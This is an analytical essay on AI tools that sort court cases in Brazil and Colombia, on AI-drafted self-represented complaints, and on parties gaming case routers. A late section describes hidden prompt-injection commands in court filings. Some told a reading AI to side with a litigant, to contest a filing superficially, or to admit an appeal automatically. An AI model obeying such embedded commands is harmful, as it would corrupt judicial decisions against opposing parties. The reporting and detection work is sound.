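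Many litigants are in this position. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that for most of the past two decades, about 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a party without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. With prisoners' cases included, it is about a third, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The article also cites a study in which plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, and Shah and Levy say self-representation is common there. A court for deposit disputes would probably be more like these courts than like a federal court.

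AI could help such people find the argument they need, and they are clearly using it. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Self-representation has also grown mostly in types of case with fairly standard documents, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patent and securities cases.

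*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined what happened to such complaints. It flagged complaints by self-represented plaintiffs as probably AI-drafted if they combined even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, excluding those on standard court forms. The last three rows cover only cases that have ended.

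| | Flagged as AI-drafted | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, if a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in win rates could easily be chance, but the difference in dismissals probably isn't. AI seems to help newcomers write complaints that look more like a lawyer's without helping them win. These results don't show whether the complaints raise better challenges to the law, because a trial court should reject even a good argument against a binding precedent, as the Kansas court did in *Brown*. Neither study counted complaints that asked a court to change a rule.

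It's also uncertain how much of the growth AI caused, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured it. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt as another possible cause. He notes that filings by people without lawyers rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included a deep recession. But the recent rise is much larger. Shah and Levy count 41,490 such cases in 2025, 79% more than the average before 2023.

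Drafting tools could learn to request a judge whenever a claim looked weak under existing law. If they did so in 10% of claims, the deposit court would receive 10,000 requests a year, twice what its judges can hear. Shah and Levy suggest that courts facing more filings might need a new lower court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI, which would make it more important that people without lawyers can move their cases out of it.

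The deposit court could make that easier by using its software to explain, before deciding a claim, which rule will settle the outcome. The court would tell the wife that an old precedent treats the deposit as her husband's and ask whether she thinks that rule is wrong. She could answer without knowing any law, and the software could turn her answer into a legal argument for the judge. Many landlords would say the 30-day deadline is wrong too, so a judge would still have to read the answers and choose which ones deserved a hearing.

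## Case sorting in the top courts of Brazil and Colombia

When thousands of litigants object to a rule, judges need help finding the few objections that deserve a hearing. Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal and Colombia's Constitutional Court have had this problem for decades, and both have built software to help sort cases. None of these tools decides a case on its own, but they are the closest working systems to a router that detects novel cases and sends them to human judges.

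### Brazil's general-repercussion filter

The Supreme Federal Tribunal hears appeals on constitutional questions. Before 2007, its rulings on these appeals bound only the parties, so it had to decide the same questions repeatedly. By the end of 2006, more than 150,000 cases were pending. Dourado and Castro's *O resgate do valor constitucional do recurso extraordinário pela repercussão geral* describes a 2006 appeal about damages after a driver hit a dog that was already dead. Like the llama claim, the appeal had strange facts but raised no new question for the court.

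Since May 2007, an appellant to Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal has had to show that the constitutional question has "general repercussion", meaning it matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the parties. The tribunal can refuse an appeal on this ground only if two-thirds of its members agree. If the question qualifies, it gets a theme number. The tribunal then decides one appeal as a sample and states its answer in a short thesis, which other courts apply to matching cases. More than 150,000 cases waited for the thesis in Theme 810, about interest and inflation adjustments on government debts.

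By mid-2024 the tribunal had created 1,309 themes, finding general repercussion in 860 and none in 431. The filter had helped reduce pending cases to fewer than 22,000, as had other changes such as online voting. Dourado and Castro, who work on precedents at the tribunal, are enthusiastic about the filter but acknowledge that nobody has complete data on how it affects the rest of the judiciary.

The filter tests whether a question is important, not whether it is new. For example, the law presumes general repercussion when a lower court contradicts the tribunal's established case law. The tribunal will usually enforce its precedent in such a case, but it can also reconsider it.

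Resistance from lower courts has produced new themes. After the decision in Theme 810, some courts kept using different interest rates because earlier final judgments had fixed them. Many appeals followed, and the tribunal created Theme 1,170 to settle whether the Theme 810 thesis or the final judgment should prevail. It decided that the thesis should. If machines had decided those cases in the lower courts, they might have applied Theme 810 every time, and the tribunal might not have noticed the question.

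### How VICTOR assigns appeals to themes

Matching appeals to themes takes a lot of work. Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020) reported in *VICTOR* that the tribunal received about 42,000 cases every six months and spent 22,000 hours sorting them, or about half an hour per case. The tribunal and the University of Brasília built a system, also called VICTOR, to suggest themes.

Salomão, Tauk and colleagues (2023), in *Inteligência Artificial*, collected descriptions of such systems from the courts that run them. VICTOR processes an appeal in about five seconds:

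1. It converts scanned pages into text.
2. It finds where each document in the file begins and ends.
3. It picks out the five types of document that staff use most: the trial judgment, the appeal court's decision, the constitutional appeal, the challenge to a refusal to admit that appeal, and court orders.
4. It checks whether the appeal fits any of the common themes it has learned, and suggests those that fit.

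The tribunal trained the working version on 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017, using the 27 most frequent themes. For step 3, *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018) describes an early training set of 6,814 documents that four lawyers labelled by hand.

The best accuracy figures come from a related research collection of 45,532 appeals, with 28 frequent themes and a "class 0" for all the others. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested several models on it. The best model for themes weights each word in a file, giving high weights to words that are common in that file but rare in others. For each of the 29 classes, 500 small decision trees then turn these weights into a score between 0 and 1. The file gets every label that scores at least 0.5.

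The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall with both wrong and missed labels.

| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Recognising document types, average of six types | 75 |
| Assigning themes, average of all 29 classes | 88 |
| Theme 810 | 95 |
| Theme 232 (the lowest score) | 69 |
| Class 0 | 91 |

An average of 88 means roughly one label in eight is wrong, if the model misses about as many labels as it wrongly adds. That is accurate enough for suggesting labels, but not for returning appeals without a check. The working system may be more or less accurate than the research model.

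In one test, removing all pages outside the five main document types lowered the score from 90 to 85, although the tribunal's legal experts had expected those five types to contain nearly all the useful information about themes. A court that chooses in advance which parts of a file to give its router could also leave out useful pages.

### Appeals outside the known themes

Class 0 was the most common label and made up 832 of 1,486 theme labels in the test of the experts' theory. It covers every theme outside the 28 frequent themes, so it does not show that an appeal raises a new legal question. An appeal on a rare theme that the tribunal settled years ago gets the same label as one on a theme it has just created.

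The research model also ignores any word that appears in fewer than 10% of the samples, because this cutoff gave the best results when assigning known themes. In the deposit court, a model with this setting would ignore the name of a phone-lock app until at least 10% of files contained it.

People deal with the appeals that VICTOR can't match. Staff check its suggestions, and an appeal with no procedural defect that fits no theme goes to a justice. This is a sensible default for a claim like the phone-lock one.

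An appeal that attacks an existing theme is at greater risk of being sorted wrongly, because it will use many of the same words as an appeal that relies on the theme. If one person asked the tribunal to abandon its thesis on government debts and another relied on it, VICTOR would probably suggest Theme 810 for both, and a hurried official could send both back to the lower courts. The wife's claim under the 1950s precedent would face the same problem. Dourado and Castro add that once a theme exists, lawyers have a heavier burden when they argue that a case is different or that the thesis should change.

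Careful staff can catch such an appeal. When Salomão's team visited in 2022, the tribunal could not yet measure a significant productivity gain from VICTOR, because staff reviewed its suggestions as thoroughly as they reviewed appeals without suggestions. Staff could save time by checking less, but they would then be more likely to miss an appeal that attacks a theme.

Courts face strong pressure to check less because most appeals fail. *Admissibilidade do recurso extraordinário no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Miranda, 2025) describes a related project that produces standard draft decisions on whether to admit appeals. Miranda helped run the project, which began with the finding that justices had upheld 99.4% of the analysed lower-court refusals to admit appeals. At that rate, a program that always upheld the refusal would match the justices in 9,940 of 10,000 cases. A router would most need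 to find the other 60, along with any appeals the justices wrongly rejected.

### Grouping cases without a list of themes

The tribunal later added three more tools. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the top court for questions about federal statutes, already had its own sorting system, Athos.

| Tool | Court | Start | Main task | Uses preset categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athos | Superior Court of Justice | 2019 | Groups similar cases | No |
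| RAFA 2030 | Supreme Federal Tribunal | 2022 | Links cases to UN development goals | Yes |
| VitórIA | Supreme Federal Tribunal | 2023 | Groups similar appeals | No |
| MARIA | Supreme Federal Tribunal | 2024 | Drafts and summarises text | Does not sort cases |

RAFA 2030 labels cases by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which have little to do with legal novelty. The tribunal trained it on only four of the 17 goals, those on health, work, inequality and justice, because the others had too few labelled cases. Staff check its suggestions and classify the remaining cases themselves. The tribunal says the tool has made the labels more consistent, but does not claim that it saves time.

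VitórIA groups appeals with similar meanings, which can reveal a subject that isn't on the list of themes. Staff can then propose a theme for the whole group. Dourado and Castro found at least nine themes in which the tribunal expressly credited the tool. One concerned teachers' pay in the municipality of Guaíba, on which VitórIA had found 247 similar appeals. The tribunal held that the question was not constitutional, so even a large group may contain nothing for the tribunal to decide.

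Theme 1,302 is closer to a gap in the law. Two earlier theses about lawyers' contributions to the Brazilian bar association seemed to conflict, so it was unclear which courts should handle claims for unpaid contributions. The appellant had pointed out the conflict, and the VitórIA software found 169 appeals raising the same problem.

Grouping works less well for the first or only appeal that raises a question, because there are no similar appeals to group it with. Such an appeal can still go to a justice, but VitórIA won't draw attention to it. The tool might have been more useful in *Gideon*. Petitions from prisoners who had been refused lawyers could have formed a large group, which would have shown that *Betts* kept causing disputes, though not whether it was wrong.

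Sometimes the text of a case cannot contain the new question. After Brazil changed its law on misconduct in public office in 2021, the tribunal wanted to decide whether the changes applied to older cases, and the justices needed a suitable case for that question. They chose an appeal filed in 2012. Because the appeal predated the changes, no analysis of its arguments would have found the question.

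### Athos and the search for overrulings

Athos represents each document as an embedding of 300 numbers. The Superior Court of Justice trained it on 328,000 documents without labels. Athos compares two documents by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

If each embedding had only two numbers, documents at (3, 4) and (6, 8) would have a similarity of 1 because their embeddings point in the same direction, while documents at (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Staff can use these scores to group documents without choosing the number of groups beforehand, or to find pending and decided cases that resemble a particular one.

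The court told Salomão and colleagues that six employees now do screening work that once took 32, and do it better. The court's AI unit says it cannot easily measure the impact of the tool, Athos, on other departments. No comparison shows how much of the change came from Athos, or whether the six employees miss more unusual cases than the 32 did.

According to the law firm BMA, the court uses Athos to look for possible new lead cases. The court has also publicised Athos as a way to find cases that might distinguish or overrule a precedent, which would make it the only system here with a function aimed directly at changes in legal doctrine. But none of the five modules the court listed for Salomão and colleagues is specifically for finding overrulings. The modules screen for repeated issues, identify known themes, compare case law, find similar cases, and separate main decisions from later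 ones.

Similarity alone can't reliably separate a brief that defends a precedent from one that attacks it, because the two may get nearly the same embedding. Athos also removes adverbs and citations in parentheses before it compares documents. If it removes "não", the Portuguese word for "not", some of the difference between the two briefs is lost. A person could still use Athos to find similar cases with conflicting results and ask whether the precedent is weakening.

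Brazil's 2015 civil procedure code and the court's own decisions restrict appeals that ask the court to revoke its binding theses. When a lower court stops such an appeal, a detector that screens cases arriving at the higher court can't find it.

Brazilian researchers have raised related objections. Pinto and Bozola (2024), in *A aplicação repetitiva de precedentes pela Inteligência Artificial judicial*, warn about software that repeatedly applies badly formulated precedents, a concern similar to Crootof's lock-in. Assumpção, in *Artificial intelligence in the management of the binding precedent system in Brazil*, warns about opacity and argues that people have a right to understand how algorithms affect their cases. Assumpção identifies four stages at which AI can intervene: choosing lead cases, applying theses to cases on hold, classifying future cases and flagging possible distinctions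 from precedent.

Dourado and Castro respond to the concern about opacity by noting that the tribunal names VitórIA in its decisions when the tool helped identify a theme. This tells the parties that software was involved, but it doesn't help someone whose appeal was put in the wrong group. When Salomão and colleagues published their report, the code for VICTOR and Athos was closed to the public.

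MARIA, the newest of the tools, writes text instead of sorting appeals. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that it was launched on 16 December 2024 as the tribunal's first generative AI tool. According to Itabira Online, the tribunal at first limited it to summarising votes and reports and suggesting responses to constitutional complaints, one type of petition. A summary could still affect which cases get attention if it leaves out a request to change the law and a justice reads it instead of the argument.

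### How Colombia's Constitutional Court chooses tutelas

Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect a basic right through a petition called a tutela. The final ruling in each case goes to the Constitutional Court, which can choose to review it. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) cites a newspaper report in which the court's president, Paola Meneses, said that 5,000 cases arrive every day. Over 240 working days, that would be 1.2 million a year. The court reviews only a tiny fraction, and the other rulings stand.

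Two justices make each selection. In April 2022 they were Meneses and Natalia Ángel Cabo, according to a court order (Corte Constitucional, 2022). A 1991 decree lets them choose by their own judgement without giving express reasons. The court's rules add criteria to guide them. One is that the case raises a novel matter. Others include the need to clarify a right, a possible disregard of precedent and the urgency of protecting someone.

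Colombia has officially made novelty a reason for review and relies on humans to recognise it. But two justices can't read every ruling. Reading 5,000 for one minute each would take 83 hours, so their choice depends heavily on what staff and software bring to their attention.

The procedure also has a safeguard that a two-track court could copy. Another justice or the national ombudsman can ask the court to review a ruling that the selection chamber has excluded. In the deposit court, a tenants' ombudsman could ask a judge to take the wife's claim from the machine. But the ombudsman would first have to learn about the claim, which would be hard if the court received thousands of similar files.

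### From Prometea to PretorIA

The Colombian court's first experiment used Prometea, a system from the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires that could help draft routine legal documents. In a pilot that began in 2018, it searched health tutelas for urgent cases. Its promoters said it could do in minutes the sorting that would take staff months, but that speed doesn't show whether it found the right cases.

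The court announced a different system, PretorIA, in 2020. Derechos Digitales' *IA e inclusión* stresses that "PretorIA no es Prometea" (PretorIA is not Prometea) and describes PretorIA as a project to make tutela selection more efficient. PretorIA finds information that matches categories the court has defined, lets staff search the rulings and displays statistics about them. It doesn't draft judgments or choose cases for review.

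This design can help the justices find more cases of a problem they already know about. If they want to review delays in cancer treatment, for instance, staff can search for rulings with those facts. But a ruling about a new kind of medical device might match only broad categories such as "health". It would remain eligible for review, but staff who relied on the filters could easily overlook it. Statistics might reveal a sudden increase in one category, though a new legal question within a familiar category would not necessarily change the totals.

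Derechos Digitales also criticises PretorIA's transparency and its handling of personal data. Tutela files can contain detailed medical information, so searching them on a large scale creates privacy risks even if a human makes every selection. The court has mainly responded to fears of automated justice by saying that the justices still choose the cases, but this does not explain how the search results influence their choices.

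*Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia* (2024) focuses on the benefits, linking judicial efficiency with access to justice and the protection of basic rights. The two views are compatible, since a search tool could help the court find serious violations and still make unfamiliar ones harder to notice. A useful evaluation would have some staff read a random sample of rulings without PretorIA, then compare the cases they considered novel with the novel cases found by staff who used it.

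### Rules that keep a person in charge

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, issued Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution requires human supervision of AI and classifies its uses by risk. Tools that find relevant precedents for a court's internal use are low-risk if they don't replace human assessment, while tools that reach conclusions about how a rule or precedent applies to particular facts are high-risk.

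In a system like VICTOR, finding a precedent can easily become deciding that it applies. Suggesting Theme 810 counts as finding a precedent, but if an official accepts the suggestion without reading the appeal, the software has in effect decided that the precedent applies.

Colombia's rules developed from a dispute over medical fees for an autistic child, in which a judge used ChatGPT while writing the ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024). It found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot. But it set out principles for using AI in the judiciary, including transparency, human control and a ban on replacing human reasoning.

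The council that administers Colombia's judiciary followed with guidelines in December 2024 that also treat AI as support for judges and not a substitute. Universidad del Rosario, which had worked on the Prometea pilot, took the same position in July 2026. As of late 2026, Colombia's justices still choose which tutelas to review, and Brazil's rules require a person to supervise tools such as VICTOR and Athos.

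## Parties who write their cases to reach or avoid a human judge

Brazilian courts have already found filings written to influence their software. Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that by November 2026 the Superior Court of Justice, which runs Athos, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Hidden text is a crude method. If a router assigned cases, a party could openly influence where its case went by choosing what to include in the filing and what to leave out.

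### Paying for a higher score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books should help a school choose applicants. But once parents know that the school counts books, they can fill an attic with unread ones.

Their model has two players. The court publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each file. A party with file x can then turn it into a different file, y, at a cost c(x, y), and picks the version with the highest payoff:

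payoff = value of the result − c(x, y)

A party rewrites a file only if the gain exceeds the cost. The court tries to classify the original files correctly, although it sees only the rewritten ones.

Suppose the deposit court's router scores each file for novelty from 0 to 100 and sends files that score at least 60 to a judge. A landlord owes a tenant £800, and the delay before a hearing is worth £100 to him. He can raise his file's score by adding arguments, such as a paragraph calling the 30-day deadline unconstitutional, and each extra point costs him £5 in drafting. He will pay for up to 19 extra points, so he can get a judge for any file that would have scored at least 41 without them.

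The court can raise the threshold to 79, so that a party who pays to add 19 points to a file's score reaches it only if the file started at 60 or higher. Hardt and colleagues proved that a threshold adjusted this way is close to the best possible rule for a broad class of costs. But the adjustment works only if all parties have similar costs and gains.

| Party | Honest score | Cost per point | Judge at threshold 60? | Judge at threshold 79? |
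|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord with one flat | 45 | £5 | Yes | No |
| Landlord with 2,000 flats | 45 | £1, by reusing old text | Yes | Yes |
| Phone-lock tenant without a lawyer | 65 | Doesn't know how to add points | Yes | No |

The higher threshold stops the small landlord, but it also stops the tenant, whose claim exposes a real gap in the law. Drafting software could make things worse. If changing the score by one point cost 50p, £100 would buy more points than the scale contains, and the score would be a poor guide to the original file.

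Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the method used a wrong estimate of how hard gaming was for them. Spam may be an easier problem than law, though, because a spammer who removes the malware link from a message defeats its purpose, while a landlord can add a far-fetched argument without weakening his main one.

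People already choose how to word a filing, or where to file it, to influence who will decide it. The US patent office assigns applications to examining units by subject, and some units grant far fewer patents than others. Patent lawyers can buy software that predicts the unit from a draft, so they can reword the application before filing. In 2021, about a quarter of new US patent suits went to a single federal judge, Alan Albright, because anyone who filed in Waco, Texas, could count on getting him. The chief judge of the district ended this in July 2022 by ordering random assignment among 12 judges.

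### Keeping a case away from a judge

A party who benefits from an old rule may want to avoid a human judge. In the phone-lock claim, the landlord can write that he "got the keys back" on the evening he deleted the tenant's access. The keys precedent then seems to apply, and the router classifies the case as ordinary. Leaving out a fact takes no effort and is harder to notice than adding an argument. The tenant can mention the app in her own filing, but she may not know that it matters.

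Even if the router sends the case to a judge, the landlord can settle before the judge rules. Suppose a firm with 2,000 flats puts the 60-day repayment sentence in all its leases, and the router correctly escalates one tenant's challenge. The firm offers her more than she could win in court, and she accepts. No judge rules on the sentence, and it stays in the other 1,999 leases. The firm may even have learned from the escalation that the claim was worth settling.

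Settlements twice kept the US Supreme Court from deciding whether the Fair Housing Act covers policies that disproportionately harm minorities, even without an intent to discriminate. Lawyers call such harm disparate impact. Federal appeals courts had uniformly allowed disparate impact claims, according to Denniston (2013), in *New fair housing case settled*, so civil rights groups had more to lose than to gain from a ruling.

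The court had scheduled argument in *Magner v. Gallagher* for 29 February 2012, but the parties agreed to drop the case about two weeks earlier. SCOTUSblog's *Fair housing case dismissed* explains that such a dismissal is automatic, even if the court is preparing to decide. In November 2013 the parties in a second case, *Mount Holly*, settled a few weeks before argument. Civil rights groups welcomed the settlement, according to the New York Times' *Fair-Housing Case Is Settled Before It Reaches Supreme Court* (2013). The campaign group Public Justice said openly in *Did We Dodge a Bullet* that removing the case from the docket let victims of discrimination keep bringing these claims.

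Orrick's *Settlement in Key Fair Housing Case Moves Forward* (2013) mentions congressional inquiries into whether federal authorities had helped settle *Magner* to protect the disparate-impact theory from review. The settlements only delayed a ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in a third case in 2015. A settlement in a deposit court would attract much less attention, and the next challenge might come much later.

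### Who can choose which cases make law

Parties that go to court often are best placed to write their cases to reach or avoid a human judge. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) calls them "repeat players" and distinguishes them from "one-shotters". A repeat player, such as an insurance company, has many similar cases, little at stake in each, and the resources to pursue its long-term interests. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car accident, rarely goes to court and mainly cares about the result of that one case.

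Repeat players can therefore settle cases that seem likely to produce a bad rule and fight those likely to produce a good one. Galanter quotes Stewart Macaulay's study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers. Because the manufacturers wanted guidelines for the future, they could afford to spend, for example, $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000.

This shouldn't be exaggerated, because Galanter notes that only a small fraction of litigation involves any disagreement about what the rules are or should be. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research confirms the relative success of repeat players, but much of that research simply compared organisations with individuals, and organisations might win more often because they have more money or stronger cases. *A Classic at 25* (1999) argues that nobody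 had yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. The housing cases also show that avoiding a precedent can serve people with little power.

### Hidden commands in court filings

Most documented attempts to influence court software are cruder than anything Galanter described. A plaintiff suing a US weight-loss surgery company hid text in a filing instructing any AI that read it to side with him. The judge barred him from filing electronically, apparently the first US sanction for such an attempt, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026).

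Brazil has had many more cases. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) describes examples from several states. In São Paulo, a judge concluded that hidden text in a claim against a bank was an attempt to influence any AI that helped sort or analyse cases. In Pará, the hidden text was an instruction for an AI to contest the filing only superficially, which would matter if the other side used AI to draft its reply. A router depends on that reply to expose a misleading description of the facts.

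The case closest to manipulating a router came before the Supreme Federal Tribunal in September 2026 and concerned racial quotas in hiring by a public prosecutor's office. Tribuna Hoje's *Cristiano Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) describes a lawyer's hidden text as an attempt to make the court's system accept an appeal automatically. The court's detection software caught it. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted what he had done and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his question. Justice Zanin, who asked prosecutors to investigate, said he didn't use AI to analyse cases. A week later the tribunal's Justice Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands, according to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026).

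The National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) has sent Brazilian courts guidance on preventing, detecting and auditing hidden commands. A note for judges in Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), treats these commands as bad-faith litigation. The known cases can't show how many attempts went unnoticed or succeeded. Courts can look for hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what a program extracts from the file. This comparison won't catch the landlord who writes about keys that never existed, because his sentence is visible on the page.

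### Making a judge less worth buying

A court could fine parties who add pointless arguments to get a human judge. Suppose a landlord gains £100 from the delay these arguments cause, but has an 80% chance of a £150 fine. His expected fine is £120, which is more than he gains, so he stops adding such arguments.

The same fine could also deter the wife who challenges the 1950s precedent. If she has a 5% chance of recovering her £800, the challenge is worth £40 to her. Early attacks on a precedent often look hopeless, so suppose there is a 50% chance that a judge would consider hers frivolous. Her expected fine is then £75, so she gives up. A better remedy for delay would be to make the landlord pay the £800 into court while he waits for a hearing. He would then gain little from waiting, and the wife could still make her argument without risking a fine.

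Randomness can also weaken the incentive to pad a file. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, list noise among the methods other researchers have studied. Suppose the deposit court replaces its threshold with a lottery in which a score of 45 gives a 45% chance of a judge. An extra point is then worth £1 to a landlord who values a judge at £100, so he won't pay £5 for it. The firm that can add points for £1 only breaks even. But the lottery hurts the phone-lock tenant, whose score of 65 used to guarantee her a hearing and now gives her a 65% chance. If the court scaled down everyone's chances to fit the judges' time, hers would fall further.

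### What a random sample can find

The random sample of routine claims that could reveal an overruling is also hard to manipulate, because no party can write a filing to get into or stay out of it, especially if the court draws it after both sides have filed. The court can use the same sample to estimate the router's miss rate, the share of cases needing a judge that the router leaves with the machine.

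Suppose judges review 2,400 of the 95,000 claims the machine handles in a year and find that 24 of them, or 1%, raised an open legal question. That suggests about 950 of the 95,000 did, with a 95% margin of error from roughly 570 to 1,330. If the router sent judges another 1,500 claims with open questions, its estimated miss rate is 950 ÷ (950 + 1,500), or 39%, with a margin of error from about 28% to 47%. That is precise enough to show that the router needs work.

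The same sample is nearly useless for finding landmark cases that the router missed. Suppose the law ought to change in ten claims a year, and the router misses six of them. A sample of 2,400 has an 86% chance of containing none of the six. If the judges find none, the court can conclude with 95% confidence only that the machine decided fewer than about 120 such claims. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, judges would have to review about 37,000 claims, more than seven times as many as they can hear.

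The court could use the reviews better by sampling claims by rule instead of from the whole pool. If the machine recorded which rule decided each claim, and its decisions rested on 300 rules, judges could read eight claims a year under each rule. Each year they would see eight of the 20 claims like the wife's, instead of one every two years. If one judge in ten resists the 1950s precedent, the first sign of resistance would appear after a little over a year instead of 20 years.

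This would help the phone-lock tenant less. Her landlord's wording puts her claim among the many thousands under the keys precedent, and judges would read only eight of those. Whoever reviewed her file would also need to check the evidence, such as the app's access log, because the landlord's description could mislead a person too.

### Secret criteria and the right to know

A court could hide its routing rule to stop parties from rewriting their files to suit it. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance, but call it "not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Secrecy would also give repeat players another advantage, because a landlord with 500 claims a year can compare the files that went to judges with those that didn't, while a tenant sees only one routing decision.

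Shao and colleagues found that hiding a rule can also increase the decision-maker's mistakes. In their model, people can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how long they remember old rules. In the worst case, the number of mistakes is multiplied either by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9, or by a factor that depends on how many different files people can rewrite to look the same.

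Under a published rule, a party who can't reach the threshold has no reason to rewrite their case, so the court sees the original file. If they have to guess the rule, they may rewrite their case anyway. The model's results are for the worst case, and the model assumes that the court learns the right answer after every decision. But the deposit court often wouldn't find out that a claim had needed a judge.

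Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code bars the publication of details about the tax authorities' risk-management systems if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation, but it also requires the authorities to pick enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Secrecy is easier to defend in taxation than in the courts, because a tax office is looking for people who hide income, while a tenant whose claim no judge heard needs to know why before she can object.

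The deposit court could publish its criteria but withhold the router itself, so that firms couldn't test thousands of drafts on a copy. It would still have to keep the random draw unpredictable. With each automated judgment, the court could state which rule decided the claim and why the router classified that rule as settled. The tenant with the phone lock would then learn that the court had treated her case as an ordinary claim about keys, and she could point out on appeal that there were no keys.
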